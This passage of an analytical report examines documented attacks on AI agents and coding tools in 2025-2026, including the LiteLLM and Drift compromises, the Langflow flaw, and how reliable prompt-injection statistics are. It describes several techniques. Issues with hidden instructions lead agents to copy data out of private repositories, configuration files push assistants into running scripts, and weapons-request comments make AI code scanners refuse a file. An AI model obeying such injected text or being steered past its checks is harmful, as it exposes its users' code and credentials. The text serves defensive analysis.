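Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra say that people have submitted a growing number of skill files with risky or malicious instructions since the start of 2026, but warn that not all of these were harmful. Skills also became more common over the same months, and a security researcher's test file would count the same as a criminal's. The number could therefore have grown without any change in the share of skills that are malicious.

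The same article describes other files that can harm whoever opens a coding project. One, submitted in March, was in a folder for Cursor, an AI code editor, inside a project that looked like a coding challenge. The file was set up to download and run code from GitHub. A Mandiant analyst confirmed that it was malicious, and the downloaded scripts strongly resembled those used in campaigns that lure programmers with fake technical tests, which researchers often attribute to North Korea. Although the file was in a Cursor folder, the attack didn't depend on an AI agent, because an ordinary editor reads that kind of file when someone opens the project.

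Two settings files that Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra found do depend on one. They make Claude Code send its requests to an unknown company's server instead of Anthropic's. The server's operator could read the developer's prompts and source code and send back its own instructions. Both files look suspicious, but they don't prove that a theft happened. A business that resold cheap access to Claude would need the same setting, and some developers may have installed it knowingly.

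### When the agent lets the attacker in

In all these cases the attacker first had to get a file, a package or an extension onto the victim's computer. A GitHub issue containing injected instructions can work without this step, because the agent fetches the attacker's text itself. The compromise of Cline, an open-source coding agent, began with such an issue in February 2026. Cline was an attractive target because, according to Help Net Security, it was among the five fastest-growing tools in a survey of agent projects by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance.

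Cisco's report describes the same method of attack. An attacker files an issue with hidden instructions on a public project. An agent connected to GitHub through an MCP server reads the issue, follows the instructions and copies data out of private repositories. Help Net Security's summary names no victim, so this example shows only that the method works.

These attacks do require an agent. A programmer who read the same issue would lose a little time at worst. Nakibly and Babo found that such attempts are rare on GitHub, but in the Cline case one led to a compromise.

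### LiteLLM and the disputed bot

LiteLLM gives programs a single way to use models from many companies. Agent frameworks such as CrewAI and Microsoft's GraphRAG depend on it, and it often handles the API keys for every model a company uses. In March 2026 someone published two backdoored versions on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. They stayed there for about three hours and drew nearly 47,000 downloads, according to Help Net Security.

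That is more than four downloads a second, so many of them probably came from automated systems that fetch the latest version whenever they rebuild a program. One company can account for hundreds of downloads this way. The figure shows how quickly a poisoned package spreads but not how many organisations it harmed.

Published accounts disagree about who was responsible. Help Net Security, summarising an OWASP report, blames an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw. In this account, the bot exploited badly configured GitHub Actions in several open-source projects in February. In March it used a compromised GitHub Actions setup for Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, to steal LiteLLM's publishing token, and then published the two versions. It supposedly needed no human direction once launched, and anyone who installed the package also received the bot.

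Google Threat Intelligence Group gives a different account, which does not mention hackerbot-claw. Google says a criminal group called TeamPCP, which it tracks as UNC6780, claimed responsibility in late March for attacks on Trivy, LiteLLM and the security company Checkmarx. TeamPCP got in through poisoned PyPI packages and malicious pull requests. It then planted a program called SANDCLOCK, which stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens from the computers where projects build their software.

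Google's and OWASP's accounts both include Trivy, but they differ on who attacked it and what the malicious code was. Google's deserves more weight because its Mandiant investigators responded to many incidents connected with the campaign, whereas OWASP compiled other people's reports. Google also describes TeamPCP's methods in its own words, which matters because criminals sometimes claim attacks they didn't carry out. Help Net Security's later article on Mandiant's findings likewise links the March compromises to UNC6780 and doesn't mention the bot.

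The two accounts would be consistent if hackerbot-claw had broken into Trivy in February and TeamPCP had used the same opening in March, but that is a guess that appears in neither account. The present evidence doesn't justify counting the LiteLLM attack as the work of an autonomous bot. Even then, a bot's involvement would show how the attacker used AI, not how an agent was attacked.

The theft didn't require an agent, since a program that steals keys from a build server works the same way whether the project is an AI agent or an online shop. LiteLLM belongs in the record because it is part of the software many agents run on and because of the keys it handles. Google says UNC6780 made money from the campaign's stolen credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups, so the campaign as a whole reached the level of harm. Google doesn't say how much of the money came from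 the LiteLLM theft.

### What UNC6780 did to AI tools

UNC6780 continued its attacks after March. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) covers Google's next report, published on 8 September. By then the group had carried out large-scale attacks through PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, a registry of ready-to-run software. It had also built a new credential stealer, DUSTMAKER, which handles AI tools in several ways.

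| Technique | Purpose | Does it depend on an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Take tokens from the memory of build servers | Publish poisoned packages that pass automated trust checks | No |
| Publish altered copies of MCP servers | Run malicious code in a tool that agents use | Only agent users are likely to install one, but the model doesn't have to be fooled |
| Add malicious code to repositories that coding assistants copy | Reach the computer where the assistant works | No, since people copy the same repositories |
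| Hide files in folders that belong to Claude and Cursor | Blend in with a developer's ordinary settings | No |
| Plant configuration files for coding assistants | Get the assistant to run the group's scripts | Yes |
| Put shocking requests in code comments | Stop an AI scanner from examining the code | Yes |

Google and Mandiant say that the group used prompt injection. Help Net Security, reporting on Mandiant's September findings, writes that UNC6780 used it against AI coding assistants and security scanners based on language models. The group wanted the assistants to act and the scanners to stop working.

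The group used malicious configuration files to push AI assistants into running its scripts, according to SecurityBrief. The malware also created commands that run automatically when someone starts or builds a project. Ordinary software executes these commands, so they don't depend on manipulating a model. Written instructions in a file that an assistant reads, by contrast, are prompt injection in the usual sense. Press accounts tend to describe these methods together, which makes it hard to tell how often the group relied on prompt injection.

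The group added comments to its malicious JavaScript that asked for help with biological or nuclear weapons. Comments don't affect how a program runs, but a language model scanning the file reads them. Models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and Google thinks the text was probably meant to make the model refuse the whole file and so never examine the malicious code below.

This works if the scanner treats a refusal as a clean result, but if the scanner blocks every file it can't check, the comment gets the malware blocked. A company that uses a model to screen code can easily test how its scanner handles refusals. It should choose to block unchecked files, although this will also block some harmless files that the model refuses for other reasons.

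Forcepoint had found a similar trick on a web page, but its author seemed to be joking. UNC6780 had a clear criminal purpose, and its malware spread through packages that companies install. The group's use of the trick is some of the best evidence that serious criminals consider prompt injection worth the effort.

There is less evidence that it succeeded. SiliconANGLE's account and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* do not mention any scanner giving up or any assistant running a script because of the group's text. The poisoned packages did succeed, but mostly by methods that would have worked without AI. Google's May report similarly found that attackers in general had made no breakthrough in defeating the security of leading models and were using traditional supply-chain methods instead.

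The May report also does not mention prompt injection by UNC6780, although it describes the group's March attacks in some detail. The group may have started using the technique between spring and September, or Google may have noticed it only later. Help Net Security's summary mentions prompt injection alongside the March incidents but gives no date for it.

The group had little need of AI in another large theft. Phoenix Security, which sells tools for managing software flaws and uses the incident to promote them, reports that UNC6780 broke into GitHub's internal systems on 19 and 20 May 2026. By its account, a poisoned Visual Studio Code extension on one developer's computer led to the theft of about 3,800 internal repositories. The attack it describes is conventional. The Amazon Q attacker had also used a Visual Studio Code extension, but added a prompt that the plan didn't need.

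UNC6780 has since released its malware as open source. Google expects other criminals to copy it, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That would make attribution harder, because investigators could no longer assume that UNC6780 was behind every DUSTMAKER infection. The group also sells stolen credentials for AI tools to other criminals, so the people who use the credentials may not be the ones who stole them.

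### Why coding agents dominate the record

Coding agents are unusually powerful, so they offer an attacker much more than an office assistant that can draft emails but not send them. Many can read a developer's files, run commands and connect to outside services, and the computers they work on often hold keys to a company's code and cloud accounts. UNC6426 needed only one developer's token to destroy data in a company's live systems.

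They also take in a lot of material from strangers. A programmer's agent may read public issues, download packages and open other people's projects. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra point out that an agent may follow a project's instruction file before it starts a task, even if the developer never reads the file. Google's researchers add that AI assistants have sped up software development, which has probably led people to check outside packages less carefully.

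Coding agents are common, too. OWASP's survey covers 53 agent projects, and 28 of them are coding agents. Help Net Security also cites an analysis by the venture capital firm a16z in which coding is the leading business use of AI by nearly a factor of ten. Coding agents would therefore probably account for many of the incidents even if every kind of agent were equally easy to attack.

But attacks on them are also much easier to discover. The Amazon Q prompt appeared in public commit logs. The Nx malware uploaded stolen data to public repositories with recognisable names, and researchers could download the malicious packages and analyse them. Security companies constantly scan the public registries for malicious packages, and Gooding and colleagues say that an automated scanner at their company, Socket, quickly flagged the Nx releases.

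An attack on the pump firm's purchasing agent would leave traces only in a private mailbox and the firm's own logs, where outsiders wouldn't find them. Coding agents may be the main target, since criminals have good reasons to prefer them. But we can't tell from incident reports how much coding agents dominate them because of attackers' choices and how much because software development is so public.

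## Incident reports: stolen access and exploited agent software

One large theft through an office agent became public because it involved so many companies that some published what they found in their own logs. In August 2025 an intruder used the access that companies had given Drift, a chat agent on their websites, to copy records from their customer databases. No published account describes the intruder deceiving Drift's language model, or even sending it a message.

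### What an OAuth token does

Drift is a chat agent owned by Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. Customers can connect Drift to other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support requests. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, used Drift to let website visitors contact it, and the agent was connected to Cloudflare's Salesforce system (Cloudflare, 2025).

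The connection uses an OAuth token. OAuth is a standard that lets one program use an account on another service without having the password. If the pump firm put a chat agent on its website and linked it to Salesforce, an administrator would log in once and approve the access the agent requested. Salesforce would then issue a token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each request. Salesforce checks that the token is valid and that it covers the data requested. Usually a second token lets the agent replace the first when it expires, so the connection can keep working for months without anyone logging in again.

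Such a token generally works for whoever holds it. A thief can use it to get into Salesforce without a code from the administrator's phone, because the administrator has already approved the connection. Changing the password may not stop the thief.

The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes how a different group, UNC6040, phoned employees and talked them into connecting a malicious app to Salesforce. The FBI explains that the app's activity could look like that of a trusted integration because Salesforce itself had issued the app's token. Activity under the Drift tokens gave even less reason for suspicion, since the Drift app was genuine and customers had connected it on purpose.

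### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant to investigate and posted the findings on its website (Salesloft's *Trust Center*). The intrusion began on 22 March 2025, four and a half months before the first known theft from a customer. Between March and June the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They also searched for secrets and copied some from programs' settings. They then got into Drift's AWS cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

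Customers could be compromised without making a mistake themselves. Google analyst Tyler McLellan says in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the intruder access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

Salesloft hasn't explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or how access to GitHub led to access to AWS. CyberScoop noted the first omission in September, and Salesloft's summary of the finished investigation covers neither step. A key left in the code or settings is an obvious possibility for the second step, and the clean-up included replacing secrets that investigators had found in code.

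According to Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thefts from customers ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. The intruder exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, then searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues therefore think the main purpose was to collect credentials. Support tickets can contain credentials because customers with a technical problem sometimes paste in a key along with the error message.

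Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August. In its first advisory, on 26 August, Google passed on Salesloft's view that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. Google withdrew this on 28 August and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the product as potentially compromised. It had found that on 9 August the intruder had also used Drift Email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and gives that date as the end of the intrusion.

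### Three minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare published a timeline, with times given to the second, of what the intruder did in its Salesforce system. It shows that the intruder prepared for several days and then carried out the theft very quickly.

| Time in August 2025 (UTC) | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 9th, 11:51 | Tested a Cloudflare customer's API token, which proved invalid |
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system with the stolen credential and listed the types of record in it |
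| 13th, 19:33 | Looked up how Cloudflare structures its support cases and ran a first broad query on them |
| 14th, from 00:17 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handle cases, and checked the limits on automated requests |
| 16th, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11 | Logged in from a new internet address and started a bulk export, which took just over three minutes |
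| 17th, 11:15 | Deleted the export job |

Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare about the problem on 23 August, six days after the export. Deleting the job had removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. The intruder had taken the text of support cases but not the attachments. Cloudflare searched the same text, found 104 of its own API tokens, and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

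The intruder accessed Salesforce directly and never used the agent. They sent each request with a valid token for an approved app, and the app had permission to read the data they requested.

However, the logins at Cloudflare came from rented servers whose internet addresses weren't on Drift's published list. Salesloft says that genuine Drift traffic comes only from the listed addresses, so Salesforce customers could treat any successful login with a Drift token from elsewhere as suspicious. A rule accepting the token only from those addresses would have blocked the Cloudflare logins, although an intruder who was already inside Drift's AWS environment might have found a way to send requests from there.

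Narrower permissions would have limited the loss regardless of the address. A chat agent that passes on visitors' questions probably doesn't need to export every support case. Cloudflare now advises companies to give outside apps only the access they need and to watch for unusually large exports.

### Seven hundred companies, or twenty-two

Austin Larsen, lead author of Google's account, told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. Salesforce said the theft had affected a "small number of customers". By September, The Hacker News (2025) had counted 22 companies that had confirmed they were affected.

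These figures measure different things, so they can all be correct. Larsen's 700 appears to include organisations whose data the intruder could have reached but may not have taken. The count of 22 leaves out any victim that did not disclose a breach. Even 700 might be a small share of Salesforce's customers, and Salesforce had good reason to describe it that way. The number of companies that lost data is at least in the twenties and probably in the hundreds, but no public source gives an exact total.

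Later reports omitted Larsen's qualification. SC Media's *Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks affected by Salesloft Drift attack campaign* says that the attack "affected more than 700" Salesforce customers.

Google attributes the theft to an unidentified intruder that it calls UNC6395 and Cloudflare calls GRUB1. Google uses "UNC" for a cluster of activity that it hasn't tied to an established group, and in August 2025 it hadn't determined UNC6395's origin or motive. The FBI calls UNC6395 a criminal group and discusses it in the same alert as UNC6040, some of whose victims received extortion emails in the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known gang. But the alert doesn't describe any such emails to UNC6395's victims, so it isn't good evidence that ShinyHunters was behind the Drift theft.

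An outsider obtained companies' records, so the case counts as harm and not only as compromise. It is less clear what the intruder gained from them. In late August, Mandiant had seen no further use of the stolen credentials in its investigations at the time. Cloudflare expects the intruder to use the data later for targeted attacks, which would be hard to trace back to a website's chat agent.

### Langflow's missing login

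An attacker can also take over the software that runs an agent. Langflow, an open-source web application, lets people build agents by dragging components onto a page and linking them. An employee with no programming experience could use it to build the pump firm's purchasing agent. The agent would need keys to the firm's mailbox and customer database, and the Langflow server is a natural place to keep them.

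Langflow deliberately lets logged-in users edit and run Python code, according to Hackread's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited, Warns CISA*. Researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai found that the part of the server that checks users' code would run anyone's code without a login. An attacker who could reach the server over the internet only had to send it a specially written request. The flaw, CVE-2025-3248, is a missing login check in an ordinary web application, and the attack doesn't involve a language model.

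Langflow's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0 on 1 April 2025, when at least 500 Langflow servers were open to the internet (Daily Security Review's *Langflow RCE Flaw Actively Exploited*). The public record of the flaw was published on 7 April (GCVE, 2025). The security company CrowdStrike says it first saw attackers exploit the flaw that month. On 5 May CISA added it to its list of flaws known to be exploited, which confirms CrowdStrike's finding from a source that doesn't sell protection (Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)*, 2025). US federal agencies had until 26 May to install the fix, take other protective measures or stop using Langflow.

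The fix added a login check but didn't isolate the code that users run from the rest of the server, as Horizon3.ai warned at the time. Someone with a stolen Langflow password could therefore still do much of what the original flaw allowed.

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) says that "numerous threat actors" have exploited the flaw since April 2025. They set up lasting access to the servers, stole credentials and installed malware. Redmond Magazine's *CrowdStrike Report Warns of Rising AI Exploits and Record Cloud Attacks* (2025) reports that some of the stolen credentials were for cloud accounts. One group used the flaw to deploy the Cerber ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files, and distributed hundreds of ransom notes. Ransomware often leaves many copies of its note on one machine, so the number of victims may be smaller. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many organisations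 the attackers broke into.

Other criminals used the flaw to add Langflow servers to Flodrix, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) that floods websites with traffic. Ransomware gangs and botnet operators do the same with any badly protected server. An intruder who controlled a Langflow server could also have rewritten its agents' instructions, for example to make a purchasing agent send payments elsewhere. CrowdStrike mentions no attacker who tried this. Its statement that the attackers "abused users' trust in AI development platforms" is misleading, because the flaw let strangers in without a login.

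Langflow has since had another serious flaw, CVE-2026-33017, which attackers began targeting within about 20 hours of its disclosure. Installing updates once a month would have been far too slow to protect a company from the first attacks.

### What decoys record

Researchers set up decoy servers, often called honeypots, to see what attackers try. A decoy looks like a real system but has no users, so nobody has an ordinary reason to connect to it. Researchers can use decoys to detect people looking for a flaw even when no victim has reported a break-in.

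The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that monitors attacks across the internet, runs decoys that log attempts to exploit known flaws. The decoys were still recording attempts on the 2025 Langflow flaw on 28 October 2026, almost nineteen months after the fix, according to GCVE. Attackers evidently either expect to find servers that nobody has updated or keep running old scanning tools because doing so takes almost no effort.

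The size of this activity is much harder to judge, because Shadowserver's figures depend heavily on what it counts:

| | 20 July 2026 | 28 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Figure for the day | 2 | 3 |
| Daily average over the previous 30 days | 1 | 7 |
| Daily average over the previous 90 days | 2 | 10 |
| Connections | 2,253 | 9 |

The July figures come from CIRCL's *CVE-2025-3248 (GCVE-0-2025-3248)*, another copy of the vulnerability record. Neither record explains what the daily figure counts. If it counts the machines that sent the requests, two machines made more than two thousand connections on 20 July. Counting connections would then suggest that attacks had fallen by more than 99% by October, while the 90-day average would suggest that they had risen fivefold. That rise is only from two a day to ten, which a handful of new scanning machines could produce, and the lower 30-day average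 in October suggests that activity had already begun to fall.

These figures also don't separate hostile scans from research. A security company counting vulnerable Langflow servers may send much the same request as a criminal. Researchers can filter out some of the research scans by excluding the addresses of known scanning projects. They can also check what the visitor does after finding the flaw, since a survey normally stops there, while an attacker goes on to install something or look for keys. Shadowserver labels the activity "in the wild attempts" with 70% confidence.

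In November 2025 criminals used 690 compromised npm packages to spread ShaiHulud, a program that copies itself and steals developers' credentials. To see how thieves use such credentials, CrowdStrike set up a decoy environment and left keys to it in a public GitHub repository. In one instance somebody used the keys to explore the account, then tried to run Anthropic's Claude 3 model in seven of the cloud provider's regions, possibly to find one where the account's owner had enabled it.

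So at least one thief thought access to a model was worth trying to get. But this is a single case, and CrowdStrike doesn't report how many other people used the keys or what they wanted. The repository was public, so whoever found the keys may have had no connection to ShaiHulud.

### A model key is not an agent's key

Stealing access to a language model doesn't by itself give a thief control of an agent that uses it. If a thief stole the pump firm's key for its model, they could send the model their own questions and leave the firm with the bill. To read the firm's email, they would also need the agent's mailbox token, because the harness fetches the email, not the model. With a login to the agent's control panel, they could give the agent orders and use everything it has access to.

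The person who found CrowdStrike's keys wanted access to the model, whereas the Drift intruder took tokens that gave access to customers' data. Some thefts involve both kinds of credential. UNC6780, the group behind many of the poisoned packages, sells stolen credentials for AI tools, and their value to a buyer depends on what each one gives access to. A count of stolen "AI credentials" that combined the two kinds would be a poor measure of how often thieves gain control of an agent.

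### Whether these count as attacks on agents

The sources disagree about what Drift is. CyberScoop calls it an AI agent in a headline, and the FBI calls it an AI chatbot. During the incident, Salesloft told customers that its "AI Agents are not impacted" and named five, none of which was Drift. Salesloft was answering a question about whether the agents would keep working while Salesforce was disconnected, so its statement isn't a finding about the intrusion. The accounts of the theft also include little about what Drift's model could do by itself with its access.

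Even if Drift is an agent, the technique was ordinary. A plain contact form with the same connection to Salesforce would have exposed the same support cases. Cory Michal, security chief at AppOmni, told CyberScoop that connections between cloud services have long been a known blind spot, but that the scale and discipline of the attack surprised him. Langflow's missing login is also a familiar kind of mistake. CrowdStrike says that the threats AI brings into business processes aren't fundamentally new. Recorded Future describes the "first agentic data breach" as still to come, but it uses the term for a breach that criminals carry out with AI agents, which doesn't describe the Drift theft.

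Those who do count such cases point to how much an agent can access. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, quoted by the journalist Quinn, calls every AI agent a "superhuman identity" and a high-value target because it is so deeply integrated. Recorded Future similarly argues that agents make a stolen identity more dangerous because they need permissions across many applications. A thief who took over the purchasing agent's access, whether by a new method or an old one, would get the mailbox, the customer records and the orders together.

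The argument is reasonable, but the Drift theft supports it less than it seems to. The intruder reached hundreds of companies because one supplier held tokens for all of them, and suppliers of many cloud products without AI also hold their customers' tokens. The theft doesn't show that an agent inside any one company had unusually wide access. At Cloudflare, the stolen credential opened one system, and the intruder took one kind of record from it. Showing that thieves get more from agents' tokens would require a comparison with tokens stolen from ordinary apps, which neither Google nor CrowdStrike offers.

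Langflow is somewhat better evidence, because a server that runs several agents may hold the credentials for every service they use, and CrowdStrike saw attackers collecting credentials there. But the ransomware and the botnet would have been just as useful to attackers on a server with no agents.

The numbers that companies report depend on which definition they use. CrowdStrike (2025) announced its threat hunting report under a headline that attackers "exploit AI agents", but the attacks it described were on tools used to build agents. CrowdStrike (2026) said that attackers had exploited AI tools at more than 90 organisations by injecting malicious prompts. The company was more careful in its full report, where it said it had responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious Nx code. That code prompted an AI agent only if it found one on the computer, so some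 of those customers may have had no agent to exploit.

The Langflow break-ins can reasonably be counted as attacks on enterprise agents, as can the Drift theft if Drift is an agent, because the attackers took the agent's access or the software it runs on. But they belong in a separate count from attacks that deceive a model, because they call for different defences and don't show whether criminals have learned to deceive one.

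Ordinary attacks have also done more confirmed damage than hidden prompts. CrowdStrike's 2026 report includes a case in which criminals hid a prompt in a phishing email to confuse the AI system screening it. CrowdStrike calls this experimentation and says such techniques haven't yet worked consistently at scale. The Langflow flaw, by contrast, had already given criminals a way to deploy ransomware.

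## What incident counts, vulnerability records and surveys add

CrowdStrike counted more than 90 customers running the malicious Nx code. By June 2026, ThreatCluster's *Prompt Injection Attacks Surge, Targeting AI Systems in 2025* (2026) had recast this count as over 90 organisations that "fell victim to prompt injection attacks". The same summary cites CrowdStrike's 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks, but that figure covers operations in which the attackers used AI themselves (TechBriefly, 2026), not attacks on agents.

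A total like this means little without knowing what was counted and out of how many cases. Most of the popular figures on prompt injection are missing one or the other.

### A 340% rise with no first source

The most widely repeated figure is a 340% rise in prompt injection attempts in a year. Kelly, writing for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents, attributes it to a report announced on 1 April 2026 by the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes widely used security standards. According to Kelly, the report also found that two thirds of successful attacks went undetected for more than 72 hours. Kelly says it drew on "industry threat intelligence from Q4 2025" but doesn't say whose.

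Neither number appears in the Center for Internet Security's announcement, *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), or in the abstract of its report, *Prompt Injections* (2026). Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes the report in some detail and doesn't mention them either. The full text could still contain the 340% figure, but Kelly's attribution is probably wrong, because an organisation warning of a growing threat would be unlikely to leave a fourfold rise out of its own press release.

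Other pages attribute the same number to a different source. UD (2026), addressing business leaders in Hong Kong, credits "OWASP's 2026 data" and says attacks rose 340% "in 2026", although it published the claim on 12 May. AI Magicx, which sells AI software, credits a "2026 LLM Security Report" from OWASP. It seems to know OWASP's work poorly, because its "2026 edition" of OWASP's top ten risks ranks excessive agency eighth, while the list OWASP published on 4 August ranks it third.

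ThreatCluster's *OrcaRouter AI Threat Report 2026 Highlights Rising Prompt Injection Risks* attributes the 340% figure to a company called OrcaRouter, while Astra Bastion's *State of AI Security 2026* attributes it to an analysis of more than 10,000 AI security incidents.

Separate studies of different data would be very unlikely to agree on exactly 340%, so one source probably published the number and others copied it. None of these pages leads back to an original count, gives the number of attacks in the first year, or explains what counts as one attack. Astra Bastion's table of contents lists a chapter on methodology, but the public page doesn't say where its incidents came from. The 340% figure is therefore not evidence of growth. Google's 32% also has gaps, but Google described the search that produced it.

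The 72-hour claim also requires a count of all successful attacks, including those nobody ever found, to establish what share went undetected for three days. At best, the figure describes attacks that eventually came to light.

UD also writes that prompt injection attacks appear in 73% of the production AI systems assessed in security audits. Vectra AI's *Prompt injection explained* credits the figure to OWASP too, but AI for Orgs' *Top 10 AI Security Threats* credits Cisco and calls 73% of systems "vulnerable". "Vulnerable" is the more plausible wording, because auditors mostly look for weaknesses and may find one that no attacker has used. None of the three pages identifies the auditors or gives the number of systems they assessed.

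### What CIS and the national agencies claim

CIS makes a much more cautious claim about growth, calling prompt injection "likely an increasing threat" to U.S. state, local, tribal and territorial governments. It bases this on the fact that these governments have widely adopted generative AI, the systems are susceptible, and attackers intend to target them.

Some data support the first reason. Help Net Security cites a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of states and territories, in which 82% said that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. Attackers therefore have more systems to target, whether or not attacks have become more frequent.

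CIS relies on "open-source reporting", meaning accounts published by others, for attackers' intentions. In its press release, CIS says it includes real-world examples in which attackers stole credentials and internal documents. But most of the examples that Help Net Security describes are proofs of concept, such as an email worm built by researchers and a coding assistant that sent part of an AWS key to an outside address in a demonstration. The exception is the wipe command in Amazon Q, which AWS says never ran. Citing CIS alongside the original accounts of these cases counts the same evidence twice.

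The joint guidance from the six national cyber security agencies bases its advice mainly on how agents work. This is reasonable, since a firm can see that its agent has too much access without knowing how many criminals are interested in it. But the agencies' procurement scenario is invented, so it can't serve as official confirmation that such attacks are common.

### Reports from people paid to look

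HackerOne runs programmes in which companies pay outside researchers to report security flaws. Prompt-injection vulnerabilities reported on its platform rose 540% in a year, according to Expert Insights' *HackerOne*. SonnyLabs' *The 2025 Prompt Injection Threat Landscape* (2025) calls this a "540% Surge in Attacks" in its headline, but its text correctly describes a rise in valid reports. A valid report usually means a researcher found a weakness with the company's permission and told the company about it.

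Researchers also had more systems to examine. HackerOne says that organisations expanded their "AI program adoption" by 270% over the same twelve months. If this refers to the number of programmes that cover AI, there were 3.7 times as many programmes and 6.4 times as many reports, so the number of reports per programme rose by about 73%:

6.4 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 1.73

A 73% rise is still large. It could mean that AI products had become easier to attack, or that more researchers had learned a technique that pays well. Neither source gives the number of reports, so the 540% figure could describe dozens or thousands.

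### Fifty-seven advisories for n8n

OWASP's survey of 53 agent projects also counts security advisories, which projects publish to tell users about flaws. According to Help Net Security, the workflow platform n8n has the most, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22, AutoGPT with 15, Dify with 13 and Roo-Code with 11.

This doesn't make n8n the most dangerous of the five, because an advisory appears only if somebody looks for a flaw, reports it, and persuades the project to publish a notice. An abandoned project may produce no advisories even if it has the same bugs as a popular one whose active security team produces many. If the pump firm chose a rival because it had only two advisories, the firm might be choosing a product that few people had examined.

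The totals also aren't adjusted for a project's age, size or number of users. Seven of the projects release updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours, so some have had many more chances than others to introduce a flaw. OWASP counted by code repository, so a flaw like EchoLeak, which was in a service that Microsoft runs on its own servers, wouldn't appear in the ranking.

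### Why many injections get no CVE

A CVE entry usually identifies a fault in particular versions of a product, so that users know what to update. Some flaws in agents fit this pattern well, because the developer can correct them in the next version. In the code editor Cursor, an attacker could tamper with the environment in which the agent ran its commands, so that a harmless command on the approved list would run the attacker's code (CVE-2026-22708). In OpenAI's Codex, the agent's own output could change the boundary of the sandbox meant to contain it (CVE-2025-59532).

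A model's tendency to follow a stranger's instructions is harder to record this way because it isn't confined to certain versions and no update removes it completely.

Many agents also run on the vendor's servers, where the vendor can change them without involving customers. Researchers showed that instructions in a shared document or calendar entry could make Google's Gemini Enterprise leak company data. Google responded by separating Gemini Enterprise from another of its search products, according to Help Net Security. The CVE catalogue is mainly a guide to what people need to patch, and customers typically have nothing to install after a change like Google's, so the vendor has less reason to publish a CVE. Hosted services can still have one, and Microsoft published a CVE for EchoLeak.

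Other attacks involve no product flaw to list. The assistant that uploaded private code for Mandiant's testers used permissions its company had given it. The intruder who took Drift's tokens used them as a legitimate program would. A company can fix such problems by changing its own settings or revoking the tokens, and neither step needs a CVE.

The catalogue therefore misses many ways of attacking an agent. A CVE also shows only that somebody found a flaw, and researchers found EchoLeak. So Vectra AI misreads the CVEs for EchoLeak, GitHub Copilot and Cursor when it writes that they "prove that attackers are actively targeting production AI systems".

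### OWASP's selected incidents

OWASP also publishes periodic round-ups of AI security incidents. The first for 2026 covers eight incidents. Only one has a CVE, for a flaw in Flowise, an open-source tool for building agents. Flowise didn't properly check JavaScript that users supplied, so an attacker could run code on the server (Paganini, 2026, *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution*). The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10, and attackers were exploiting it by April. Like the Langflow flaw, it is an ordinary software bug that can be exploited without deceiving a model, so someone who searched this round-up for CVEs would find one real attack and no prompt injection.

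Not all eight incidents were attacks on agents, either. One of the most prominent was a breach of Mexican government agencies that exposed about 150 GB of data. The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to automate their reconnaissance and help develop exploits, according to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*.

The drop from eight cases in OWASP's first round-up to six in its second reflects the editors' choices, so it can't be used to measure attackers' activity. OWASP (2026) says the first isn't meant to be exhaustive and the second mixes incidents with technical disclosures. The third is also a selection. The first covers 1 January to 11 April and the second starts on 1 April, so an incident from early April could appear in both.

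OWASP compared incidents with expert opinion more directly in its August list of top risks for applications built on language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row. But if OWASP had ranked risks by recorded incidents alone, prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

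OWASP argues that the count understates the risk because "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would also be low if criminals rarely tried, or if victims never found out that a hidden instruction had caused a leak. Analysts may also have filed some leaks caused by injection under "sensitive information disclosure", the second risk on the list. Proofpoint's observations give some independent support to the idea that criminals rarely try, at least for email.

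### Eight cases that spread

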